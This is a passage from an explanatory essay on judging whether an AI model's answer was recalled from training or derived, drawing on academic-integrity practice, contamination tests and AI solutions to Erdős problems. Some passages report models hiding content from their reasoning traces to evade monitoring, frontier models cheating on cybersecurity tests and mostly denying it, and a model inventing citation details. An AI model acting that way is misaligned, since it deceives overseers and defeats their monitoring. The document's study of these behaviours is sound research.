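The false-positive rate matters more to an innocent student, and the published scores allow a rough estimate of it. On the longer assignments, before GPT-4's texts were added, the verifier was right about 72% of the time overall and rejected 69% of the texts by a different student. Half the cases were genuine matches, so it must have accepted about 76% of those and wrongly rejected about 24%. The same calculation gives a false-positive rate of about 17% for the short answers. Both estimates are approximate because the accuracy measure gives partial credit for undecided cases. Oliveira and colleagues present the method as a way to support students' writing rather than punish them, which seems right given these error rates. They didn't test texts that mix human and AI writing, the nearest equivalent to a copied paragraph inside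 an original answer.

Newer work hasn't settled how well stylometry detects contract cheating. *Style-First Authorship Verification for Academic Integrity in the Generative AI Era* (Jang, Le and Wang, 2026) used real high-school essays and reports beating simpler word-based methods by over 25%, but calls its results preliminary. *Substantiating contract cheating* (2026), a guide by Australia's higher-education regulator, TEQSA, recommends caution with stylometry because investigators rarely know a student's usual style.

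### The same evidence for a model

Investigators now combine several kinds of evidence, and each has a counterpart for a model.

| Evidence about a student | Counterpart for a model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier work | Fresh answers to similar prompts | A model has no stable personal level |
| Document metadata and drafts | Logs and reasoning traces | Recall from the weights leaves no log |
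| Unusual references or a poor fit to the task | Leftovers from another text | Original answers contain similar mistakes |
| Oral examination | Follow-up questions | A model can explain a text it didn't devise |

Comparing a suspicious passage with earlier work is much easier for a model than for a student. A university may have two or three essays that it knows a student wrote, whereas an examiner can generate hundreds of answers from a model in an afternoon, provided the same version is still available. Some prompts should repeat the original question to show whether the suspicious passage comes back, and others should only resemble it to show how the model normally writes. If 12 of 50 answers to the repeated question contain the passage nearly word for word while everything around it changes, the model may well have memorized it, though a standard definition would recur in the same way.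 The examiner should keep the two sets of answers apart, because a passage that the model recites often would otherwise look like part of its normal style.

A model's past performance is a worse guide to whether its work is original than a student's is. A marker may reasonably suspect an essay that is far better than anything the student has written in class. But a model can fail at a simple problem and solve a hard one, and the quality of its answers depends on the prompt, the settings and luck. GPT-5 gave Guruswami and Gopalan several faulty arguments before it produced the short, correct proof that matched Alon's. That jump would look like outside help if a student made it, but for a model it might be one success among many attempts. A model that solves problems of a certain difficulty one time in ten will succeed at least once in five attempts about 41% of the time.

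Microsoft Word tags the text added in each editing session with a code, which it stores in the document's metadata. Investigators can compare these codes to see whether a large section was added all at once, as it would be if the student had pasted it. For a language model, a log of searches and opened pages similarly shows text that came from outside. The log doesn't record what the model recalls from its weights, so an empty log rules out only text retrieved from outside.

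A reasoning trace is the nearest thing to a draft. If the key step appears only after several failed attempts that lead towards it, the trace is some evidence that the model worked it out. If a polished proof appears all at once, the model may have recalled it, but it may also have done work that the trace doesn't show. Examiners should also look for evidence in the model's favour. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* reports on a student whose university gave them zero for using AI. The ombudsman found that the university hadn't properly considered the student's planning and preparation. The university then reconsidered the case and decided there had been no misconduct.

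**Unusual references and a poor fit to the task.** Aberystwyth University's *Contract cheating checklist* includes odd referencing and an unusually low text-matching score among its warning signs. Juola adds British spellings in a paper for an American university. In a model's answer, the equivalent would be a leftover from another document, such as a mention of "Lemma 3.2" when there are no numbered lemmas, an undefined symbol, or a proof of a slightly more general statement than the user asked for. These leftovers often contain something to search for.

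Passages that don't fit the assignment may be less common in text a model reproduces than in bought essays, because a hired writer often doesn't know the course, while a model tends to recall text that suits the prompt. Models also make up references in otherwise original answers, so a false citation is a fault but poor evidence of copying.

**Oral examination.** Students who wrote an essay should be able to discuss it, but the test is imperfect even for students. In *How well do students know their writing?*, Quesnel and Stoesz (2025) studied Auth+, an automated substitute for an oral exam that quizzes students on their own assignments. Nine of the 23 students with scores on the final paper fell below the pass mark, though nobody established that any of them had cheated. Scores were related to how well students remembered a short passage about a bank robbery, and not to other signs of contract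 cheating. Preliminary results from the team's later experiments also suggest that someone who studies an outsourced text before the quiz can score well enough to avoid suspicion.

A model has an even greater advantage because its answer is still in the context window when the examiner asks about it. Questions about what the answer says therefore test only whether the model can read it. The model may also explain a recited proof fluently, because it can explain nearly any proof that a user pastes in. An examiner can check how informative the explanations are by giving a fresh session of the same model a published proof of similar difficulty and asking the same questions. If the answers are just as good, explaining the suspicious proof well is no evidence that the model devised it. Follow-up questions work better when they alter the problem, so that repeating the explanation isn't enough.

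Asking a model where an argument comes from is much more useful than asking whether it copied the argument, because the answer may name a source that the examiner can look up. Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Heads we win, tails you lose*, point out that language models can't reliably recognize their own output and sometimes confidently claim to have written a text that they didn't. An examiner therefore shouldn't treat a model's "yes, I reproduced that" as a confession.

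Students can forget details of their work before an oral exam, a problem that doesn't apply to language models. *AI and academic misconduct* (OIA, 2025) summarizes a case in which a student complained that a long gap between submitting the work and the oral exam had affected their recall, and the ombudsman found the complaint justified. With a language model, an examiner can reopen a saved conversation months later with every word intact, although the company may have replaced the model in the meantime.

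### Why a score only starts an inquiry

Universities in Australia and in England and Wales decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, so misconduct must be more likely than not. The *Casework note* from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the student ombudsman for England and Wales, puts the burden of proof on the university. The Australian regulator, TEQSA, also asks for "clear and convincing evidence", which in American law is a stricter standard than the balance of probabilities.

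Under either standard, a software score is a reason to investigate, not a finding. TEQSA describes early warning signs as triggers for an investigation that draws on several sources of data. Lakehead University's *Use of AI Detection Tools in Academic Integrity Investigations* (2025) strongly advises instructors not to rely on a detector alone. In Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, Turnitin's vice-president of AI also says that a detection should start a conversation between teacher and student.

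A detector's score isn't the probability that a student cheated. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) asks what "98% AI-generated" means. It could be the chance that AI wrote the essay, the chance that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks like AI writing.

False-positive rates also depend heavily on the detector and the writer. Schnell describes a test by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native speakers of English. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports rates from under 1% to nearly 100% for different detectors on the same academic texts, all written before ChatGPT. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low rates for two commercial detectors on older application essays, but one detector's rate rose tenfold when the researchers relaxed the confidence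 threshold and counted essays it had labelled "mixed". The rates were higher per applicant than per essay, since each applicant submits several. Checking an answer paragraph by paragraph raises its false-positive rate in the same way.

Suppose that a fifth of the essays in a class are AI-written and a detector catches 80% of them. About 95% of its flags are correct if its false-positive rate is 1%, which easily meets the balance-of-probabilities standard, but only 25% are correct if the rate is 61%. A university that doesn't know the rate for this kind of student can't tell whether a flag is probably correct. An examiner with a style score for a model's answer has the same problem until they have tested original answers of the same kind, but at least they can generate those.

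Running more detectors helps less than it seems to. In Liang's test, all seven detectors flagged the same 18 of the 91 human essays. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about three at most. Bassett and colleagues argue that such agreement reflects shared flaws. Three style tests on one paragraph are likewise not independent evidence, but a style test and a search log are much closer to independent.

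Bassett and colleagues go further and argue that universities shouldn't use AI detectors at all, because nothing outside the software can conclusively confirm the result. That seems too strong, since a document's editing history sometimes can, and the balance of probabilities doesn't require certainty. But their objection is a good reason to trust text matching more than style scores. If an answer shares 60 words with an older essay, anyone can check the match by reading the two side by side, which isn't possible with a style score of 0.83.

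They also warn about confirmation bias. Once staff suspect a student, they may read any change from earlier work as proof and overlook ordinary explanations such as progress or illness. An examiner can reduce this risk by choosing the comparison answers and the threshold before looking at the suspicious passage, or by asking a colleague to judge several passages without telling them which one is suspected.

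A false accusation can harm the person who published a model's answer, even though it doesn't harm the model as it would a student. RNZ (2025) reports that an Australian university accused about 6,000 students of academic misconduct in a year, mostly over AI, and that many had done nothing wrong. Even in an interview, examiners can misunderstand a student. In *Catching the wrong students*, Aformeziem describes a non-native English speaker who told a panel that they had looked up synonyms on Google. The panel treated this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI, and the ombudsman later upheld part of the student's complaint. Anyone who has relied on a suspicious answer should be able to see the evidence, supply their prompts and notes, and correct the examiner's account of what they said.

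## Testing whether reasoning was recalled or worked out

Comparing a model's argument with published text, in wording or even in meaning, reveals little about how the model arrived at it. A model can recall a proof and write it in new notation, as GPT-5 may have done with Noga Alon's proof. It can also solve a new problem using stock phrases that appear in thousands of papers, such as "without loss of generality". Researchers therefore test models on altered problems, or on problems whose answers nobody could have published.

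Researchers developed most of these tests to detect contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions in a model's training data, which can inflate the model's score. Most of the tests therefore give an average over many questions, whereas an examiner needs to explain a single answer.

### Altered problems

Suppose pens are three for £2 and the question is what 12 pens cost. The answer is £8. If the question changes to 18 pens, a model that works out the price will answer £12, while one that recalls the original answer may still give £8. An answer of £11 would be a mistake but not a sign of recall, so a test needs to record which wrong answers a model gives as well as how many.

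*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies this logic to questions that a model already answers correctly without writing any reasoning. It tests the model on one version of each question with a single number changed, which should change the answer, and another that is only reworded, which should leave the answer the same. *ReverseMath* (2026) hides one of the numbers, supplies the original answer and asks for the hidden number. The pen question would become "How many pens can you buy for £8?"

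An early study, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), changed the rules of familiar tasks, for example by having models add numbers in base nine, where 15 + 14 is 30, not 29. GPT-4 and the other models did substantially worse under the unfamiliar rules, even when a separate check showed that they understood the rules. But they usually did better than chance, so they weren't only repeating what they had seen.

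In the best-known test of this type, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and made 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. Accuracy fell on the variants across the 25 models they tested, and they concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of those models. After accounting for the fact that the 50 variants of each question aren't independent, they found a statistically significant change in only eight models. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. Correcting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which they could find no explanation except patterns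 learned in training.

This is a good reason to doubt the broad conclusion of *GSM-Symbolic*, though a statistically insignificant drop may still be real, especially with only 100 original questions. All 20 models had under 30 billion parameters and are now old, so we can't infer much about current systems from either study.

Changing a number can also change the mathematics, as *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out. If pens are sold in packs, asking for 13 instead of 12 raises the question of whether the shop will split one. Changes that preserve the meaning avoid this problem. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) replaces the names in 341 problems and the number formats in another 336, such as by turning "$5" into "5 dollars". It counts a "flip" when a model gets the original right and the variant wrong. An examiner should also count flips in the other direction, because a model that is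 merely erratic will produce both kinds. Twenty flips one way and 18 the other would be little evidence of recall.

Results also depend on the kind of change. On *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a set of altered word problems in Bengali, the best models were right over 85% of the time when the numbers were changed and nearly 90% when the problem was reworded. No model exceeded 31.8% in the "critical thinking" category. In the English benchmark it adapts, questions in that category leave out information needed for the answer. A model that answers anyway may be drawing on a memorized version of the complete question, or it may just treat every question as answerable.

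Altered problems also exist at research level. *PHYRD* (2026) has 63 problems that ask a model to derive a published result in theoretical physics and 43 that change the conditions of such a result.

An examiner could test GPT-5's proof of Alon's theorem by changing when a check misses a clique. In the original problem, this happens when they share an even number of lines. The examiner could make it a multiple of three instead. The proof must then use remainders after division by three, so each variable can be 0, 1 or 2, and multiplying two variables no longer counts a line correctly. Squaring the variables fixes this, because the squares leave remainders of 0, 1 and 1. But it doubles the degree of each equation, so the method proves only that about n/4 checks are necessary, not n/2.

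A model that repeats the old equations is probably reciting. One that makes the repair can use the argument, but it may still have learned it from Alon. Passing any altered-problem test therefore shows that a model can adapt an argument but doesn't show that the model devised it.

### Problems newer than the training data

A model can't have memorized a problem first written after its training ended. If it does much better on older problems of the same kind, memorization may be the reason.

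The new problems may be harder, though. Suppose a model scores 90% on a 2024 contest, which it could have seen, and 70% on a 2026 contest, which it couldn't. An earlier model that could have seen neither scores 50% on the first and 40% on the second. The earlier model's 10-point drop must have another cause, so perhaps only half of the later model's 20-point drop is due to memorization. Contests also have few problems. The AIME, an American mathematics competition often used to test models, has 30 a year, and a fall from 24 correct answers to 18 wouldn't be statistically significant.

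A new problem may also resemble an old one. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) notes that researchers found problems similar to several from AIME 2025 that were online before the contest. An examiner also needs to switch off web search and find out when the model's training ended, since companies often train a model further after the main stage.

Researchers can be more certain that problems are new if they generate them at random. Reinforcement learning normally improves a model by rewarding correct answers, but other researchers had found that even random rewards raised the scores of Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead trained and tested a model on randomly generated arithmetic expressions, and only rewards for correct answers produced steady improvement. They concluded that random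 rewards had helped the model retrieve memorized answers to MATH-500.

That is plausible, but long arithmetic expressions also differ from competition problems in ways other than novelty. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to a chat format that had lowered its starting score.

### Completing a question from its opening words

If a model can complete a question from only its opening, the question was probably in its training data. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed a MATH-500 question about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different question.

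The table shows how often three models completed questions exactly after seeing the first 60% of each.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two newest sets appeared after the models' release. The contrast is strong evidence that the Qwen models had memorized many of the older questions.

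Anand's audit of the method on seven models shows that it can wrongly suggest recall when only a short ending is missing, because short endings are often predictable from what comes before. Under a looser standard that accepted close matches, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 31.5% of MATH-500 questions with eight words or fewer left, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25 left. When the models saw 80% of each question, they exactly completed 6.2% of problems from AIME 2026, which was held after all seven had been trained. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n". When the models saw 60% or less of the question, they produced no exact matches on recent AIME problems, so Wu and colleagues' main result stands.

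Anand recommends leaving at least 15 words of each question for the model to complete and running the same test on models from other companies. If those models can also complete a question, its ending is probably predictable. Counting only questions that the other model families failed to complete reduced the share of MATH-500 flagged for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% to 11.4%. For each of the five models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, at most 1.6% of the questions remained flagged.

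The test also misses cases. DeepSeek built a reasoning model by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further, and that model completed only 2.6% of the questions exactly. It may have kept some advantage from the memorized questions while losing the ability to recite them, though Anand says this isn't proven.

A model that can complete a question has memorized the question, but not necessarily its solution. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly when given only the first 60% of each, but it could have restored the missing words and then solved the problem. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) doesn't make this distinction. It reports contamination scores of 26% to 71% on MATH for four small models and 0% on a slightly altered version of GSM8K, and infers that the models solve many of the original questions from memory. The 0% score shows that the models hadn't memorized the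 altered wording, but they may still have been able to solve the altered questions.

### Memorization one token at a time

A written solution can mix recalled and original steps, so some researchers look for memorization within it. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called STIM. For each token, STIM takes the model's 20 most likely candidates and looks up how often each one followed the same preceding words in the training data. If the most frequent candidates are also the ones the model gives the highest probability, the score is close to 1, which suggests the model is repeating a common pattern from its training data. Two other scores make similar comparisons with influential words in the question and earlier in the answer.

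In one example, a model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list, and it wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The score was 0.81 for the immediately preceding words and 0.03 for the question. The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the training data, so the model seems to have continued a familiar phrase instead of counting.

Li and colleagues found that OLMo 2 13B's accuracy on school word problems fell from 82.0% to 25.6% when they made the numbers longer, turned them into decimals or wrote them in binary. In faulty steps on the original problems, the preceding words were the strongest of the three influences for 67% of the wrong tokens. This is limited evidence, because one of the three always comes out strongest, even if all are weak. More usefully, the highest-scoring token in a faulty step was wrong 45.5% of the time, compared with 15.8% for a token picked at random.

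On familiar problems, correct steps scored higher than incorrect ones, so a high score doesn't mean that a step is wrong. For example, the most frequent continuation of "2 + 2 =" is also the right one. The score reflects frequencies across the whole training set, so STIM can help explain why a model made a mistake, but it can't identify a particular source, such as the paper a proof came from. STIM also requires publicly searchable training data, which few models have.

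### Membership inference

Membership inference means guessing from a model's probabilities whether a text was in its training data. The simplest version flags any text to which the model gives an unusually high probability. A more careful version compares the text with paraphrases. Suppose a model gives the tokens of a published proof an average probability of 0.6, but gives those of several paraphrases only 0.3. The published wording may have been in its training data, or the paraphrases may be clumsy. Other versions compare the model's probabilities with those of a second model that wasn't trained on the text.

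In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues tested ten detection methods by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions from six benchmarks, along with worked solutions. They measured how often each method gave a higher score to a question the model had trained on than to one it hadn't. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

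LiRA, which uses a second model for comparison, scored 89.1%, and a method based on the model's own probabilities scored 75.5%. After brief reinforcement learning on other questions, their scores fell to 80.1% and 61.3%. But the model kept its advantage from the leaked questions, averaging 45.6% on the benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model that had the same training without them.

Detection was harder still when contamination happened at the end of training. Wang and colleagues took models that already wrote out their reasoning and trained them on benchmark questions with worked solutions. The average score of one eight-billion-parameter model rose from 48.4% to 60.1%. Yet most detectors did little better than guessing, and LiRA reached only 61.3% on that model. The training also made the models more confident on similar questions they hadn't seen. They may therefore have learned methods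 as well as answers, so an inflated benchmark score doesn't necessarily come from recall alone.

A high detection rate can be misleading. If all the texts a model was trained on are from 2023 and all the comparison texts are from 2026, a detector may only be distinguishing old writing from new. Anand cites several studies in which membership inference did little better than chance when the two groups of texts were similar.

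A correct result would show only that the model had been trained on a paper, not that the answer came from it. The method also requires token probabilities for the suspected text, which companies rarely provide for their leading models.

### New problems that models have solved

Anyone who claims that language models only recite has to explain how they solve problems without published solutions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Many adapt a recent paper by changing its conditions, much like altered problems but at research level. The answers are numbers or expressions that are hard to guess. The researchers ran each model once with web search and once without.

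| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Some of the experts had used AI tools on their problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that solutions leaked. But leaks are a poor explanation for Astra's score, because a model repeating a leaked solution would have repeated any errors in it. In several cases, Astra's answer at first looked wrong because it disagreed with the expert's. The experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and their corrected answers agreed with Astra's.

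The same study also provides evidence of recall. Many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers that the researchers didn't supply, and one uses notation that a person would have to look up. Since switching off web search made little difference, Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. The models may have rederived some of the formulas, but it would be hard for them to work out someone's notation without having seen it.

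Most likely, the best models recall known formulas and then do new work with them. A result obtained this way can be original and still need a citation for its method.

In some failures, the model seems to have followed a source too closely. One problem changes a published calculation from five dimensions to four, but Gemini and GLM both used the five-dimensional formulas. On another problem, Opus took its starting values from a related paper instead of the prompt. All three mistakes occurred with web search on, and Opus didn't make its mistake with search off, so finding the paper may have caused it.

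AI agents have also solved important open problems in mathematics. Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and a long-standing conjecture about percolation. A model can't recall a proof that doesn't exist, although an apparently open problem sometimes turns out to have an overlooked solution. The claim that models only recite is therefore false. But a model that solved one open problem may still have copied its next proof, so an examiner has to check each answer separately.

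### What a reasoning trace can show

The best evidence in a reasoning trace is a named source that the final answer leaves out. If the trace contains "this is Alon's argument with Chevalley–Warning" and the answer presents the proof without mentioning Alon, the examiner has good evidence of both recall and missing attribution. The examiner should still read Alon's paper, because models sometimes attach the wrong name to an argument.

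A trace that mentions no source is much weaker evidence, because a model can solve a problem without writing down its working. This ability has grown quickly. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make models easier to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes.

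An examiner can therefore infer less from missing work. When an earlier model correctly answered a half-hour problem without showing its work, recall was a reasonable explanation, but Astra may have solved the problem without writing out the steps.

The institute also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they do so less reliably over tens of thousands of words. It gave no figures for how often models omit content this way in ordinary use, so the finding is no reason to assume that a model has hidden its source.

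Training may make a model's reasoning traces less informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result gives a model no particular incentive to keep its reasoning readable. Training that directly rewards how the reasoning looks could make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer.

A detailed reasoning trace doesn't prove that the reasoning was original. Qwen2.5-7B reproduced a memorized question about 2²⁴ and then wrote a full derivation, which could also have been in its training data.

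### Asking whether a model recognizes a problem

An examiner might ask the model whether it has seen a problem before. There is little direct evidence on how truthfully models can answer, but research on related questions isn't encouraging.

*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tested whether models can tell when they know a word but can't retrieve it, like a person with a word on the tip of their tongue. If their reports were accurate, models would say they knew a word much more often when they could later recognize it. But when models were asked just after a wrong answer, the odds that they said this were only 1.06 times as high for words they could later recognize as for words they couldn't.

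*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes that what models say about themselves is mostly generic and that deployed models lack self-knowledge, although nothing rules out their acquiring it through training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), however, cites research in which larger models' probabilities predicted fairly well whether their answers were right, but notes that a model may have learned to judge which topics it knows without examining how it produced a particular answer.

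*Mirage of Mastery* (2025) found that models tend to mistake recall for reasoning, and that having seen similar problems makes them overconfident about what they can solve. A model may therefore be especially likely to claim it can derive a result when it has memorized the derivation.

A model may also give a false answer about something it did moments earlier. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that five leading models had cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

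An examiner who wants to use a model's answer about whether it has seen a problem should first measure how reliable such answers are. Suppose the examiner asks about 40 well-known problems and 40 written after the model's training, and the model claims to recognize 30 of the old ones and 24 of the new ones. If the examiner thought there was a 50% chance that the model had seen the disputed problem, a "yes" would raise that chance only to 56%. If the model had claimed to recognize just two of the new problems, a "yes" would raise it to 94%.

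## A worked case: AI solutions to the Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. Since 2025, AI companies and hobbyists have tried language models on them, and others have had to work out which of the solutions were new. Much of that work happened in public, so readers can see how the claims of originality held up.

The problems come from a website that Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, started in 2023. He wanted to keep track of which ones people had solved, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) explains that "open" on his list means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched online for a published solution and didn't find one.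 An open problem may therefore be a famous challenge, or somebody may have solved it decades ago without knowing that Erdős had asked.

### Ten solutions that already existed

In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney found a reference for one of the open problems while searching the literature with ChatGPT. Scientific American reports that he and Mark Sellke, a mathematician working at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

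Sellke announced that GPT-5 had dealt with ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then wrote that it had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) quotes Bloom's reply that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers. Weil deleted his post. The mistake was in his description of ChatGPT's answers, which weren't themselves dishonest about authorship because they had named their sources.

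On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, made a similar mistake with a proof from GPT-5.2. He posted it as a solution to Problem 333, believing it was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem entirely on its own before any human had. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted that he had "fallen for this twice now" and asked the site's members to search the literature more carefully.

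### From 700 problems to four new solutions

Feng and colleagues, most of whom worked at or with Google DeepMind, made the most systematic check. Between December 2 and 9, 2025, they ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems then marked open.

| Stage | Problems left |
|---|---|
| Marked open on Bloom's site | 700 |
| Aletheia's own verifier judged the solution possibly correct | 212 |
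| People could grade the solution as right or wrong | 200 |
| The mathematics was correct | 63 |
| The solution answered the question Erdős intended | 13 |
| Nobody has found an earlier solution | 4 |

Mathematicians, mostly not specialists in the relevant fields, first narrowed the 212 responses to 27 serious candidates, which specialists then examined. Twelve responses were too ambiguous to grade, for instance because the question was open-ended. Of the 63 correct solutions, 50 answered a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often a trivial one. Some problems contained copying errors or omissions. More often, Aletheia misinterpreted a technical term because nobody had given it the definitions on Bloom's site.

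Feng and colleagues sorted the remaining 13 into four categories.

| Category | What Aletheia produced | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | The first known solution | 652, 1051 |
| Partial AI solution | The first known answer to one part of the problem | 654, 1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | Its own argument, though a human solution already existed | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Literature identification | A reference to an existing solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

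Aletheia credited the earlier work in its five literature identifications, so they aren't unattributed reproduction, although it made up publication details for one unpublished paper. It gave its own argument for the other eight problems, half of which already had a human solution. That share is far higher than any measured in ordinary chatbot use, but it comes from only eight problems that few people had worked on, so it is useful only for judging similar claims.

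Even a new solution can contain a faulty citation. Aletheia's solution to Problem 652 follows almost immediately from a known theorem, which Aletheia cited as Theorem 2.1 of a 1992 paper. The team couldn't find that theorem there, but they found a similar one, with different exponents, in a 1998 paper by the same two mathematicians. They also judged that none of the four new solutions would make a research paper on its own.

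### Why five became four

At one stage the team thought nine of Aletheia's solutions were new. The first version of their study, published in January 2026, listed five as new and eight as already in the literature. A revision dated February 5 lists four as new and nine as already in the literature. Each reduction came from finding earlier work, not errors in the proofs.

The two published versions differ on Problem 935, which is about the "powerful part" of a product of consecutive whole numbers, meaning the part made up of primes that divide the product more than once. For example, 8 × 9 × 10 = 720 = 2⁴ × 3² × 5, so its powerful part is 2⁴ × 3² = 144. Aletheia showed how to find runs of consecutive numbers starting at *n* whose product has a powerful part as many times larger than *n*² as you like.

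Wouter van Doorn then pointed out that almost the same question appears under Problem 367 on the same website. He had posted the same construction there on November 20, 2025. Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's logs and confirmed that it hadn't opened that page. The comment was also too recent to be in the underlying model's training data.

This is the study's best evidence of independent rediscovery, because the team could rule out both a web search and recall of van Doorn's comment. But rediscovery doesn't make the argument original. The team says the argument is well known to experts and at the level of a graduate exercise, so the model could have learned all the parts elsewhere.

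### "Subconscious plagiarism"

For the other three rediscoveries, the earlier solutions were old enough to be in the training data. The team again searched the logs and found no sign that Aletheia had taken its solutions directly from the earlier ones. They acknowledge that this search couldn't rule out Aletheia having learned the solutions in training or picked them up from an intermediate source. They call this risk "subconscious plagiarism", meaning that an AI reproduces knowledge from its training without acknowledging the source.

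Feng and colleagues' clearest example is Problem 1089. The problem is to find how many points are needed in a space of many dimensions to guarantee a given number of different distances between them. A 1981 paper had answered it in a passing remark, apparently without its authors realizing that Erdős had posed the question. Aletheia never opens that paper in the logs, but the paper's sequel comes up many times. Feng and colleagues call this a "very likely case" of subconscious plagiarism. They still list it as an independent rediscovery, a label that is misleading on its own because their definition requires only that the model didn't take the solution directly from the source.

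A different DeepMind model solved a stronger version of Problem 75 with essentially the same argument as a 1982 paper Erdős co-wrote, but didn't cite the paper. The team found it hard to tell from the logs whether the model had rediscovered the argument or plagiarized it.

### Problem 397 and the 2012 selection test

The central binomial coefficient of *m* is the number of ways to choose *m* things from 2*m*. For *m* = 3 it is 20. Problem 397 is to determine whether there are only finitely many ways to make two products of these coefficients equal, using different values of *m* throughout.

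Aletheia showed that there are infinitely many. For any whole number *k* from 3 upwards, these two sets give the same product:

- *k*, 2*k* − 2 and 8*k*² − 8*k* + 2
- *k* − 1, 2*k* and 8*k*² − 8*k* + 1

With *k* = 3, the sets are {3, 4, 50} and {2, 6, 49}. The coefficients for 3 and 4 multiply to 20 × 70 = 1,400, and those for 2 and 6 multiply to 6 × 924 = 5,544, which is 3.96 times as much. The coefficient for 50 is exactly 3.96 times the coefficient for 49, so the coefficients for each full set have the same product.

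GPT-5.2 Pro later gave the same counterexample. Aristotle, a tool made by the startup Harmonic, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. eWeek's *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem* reported it as an original proof, in contrast to the episode in October. The problem then turned out to be essentially the same as one from the 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. The test problem was on a public forum, where one person had called it "too easy".

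Recall is a realistic explanation, since the question had been online for more than 13 years. Two companies' models found the same counterexample, which may have happened because both learned from the same page or because it was the easiest construction to find.

The study compares only the questions. Comparing Aletheia's construction with the solutions people gave to the Chinese problem might also help. There are other constructions, including an infinite family that contains the sets {4, 7, 16, 1007} and {5, 6, 15, 1008}, so a match would be some evidence that Aletheia reproduced a known solution. The evidence would be modest, because once you have chosen *k* and 2*k* − 2 for one side and *k* − 1 and 2*k* for the other, only one pair of consecutive numbers will make the products equal.

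The evidence so far doesn't favour either recall or independent rediscovery. A completion test on the Chinese question could show at most that the models had memorized the question.

### Problem 281 and an obscure theorem

Problem 281 starts with an infinite list of whole numbers. For each number on the list, you choose a remainder and cross out every integer that leaves that remainder when divided by the number. Suppose that, whatever remainders you choose, the integers that survive the whole list have density zero. Is there a point in the list, the same for every choice of remainders, by which fewer than 1% of the integers survive, and is there such a point for any other positive percentage?

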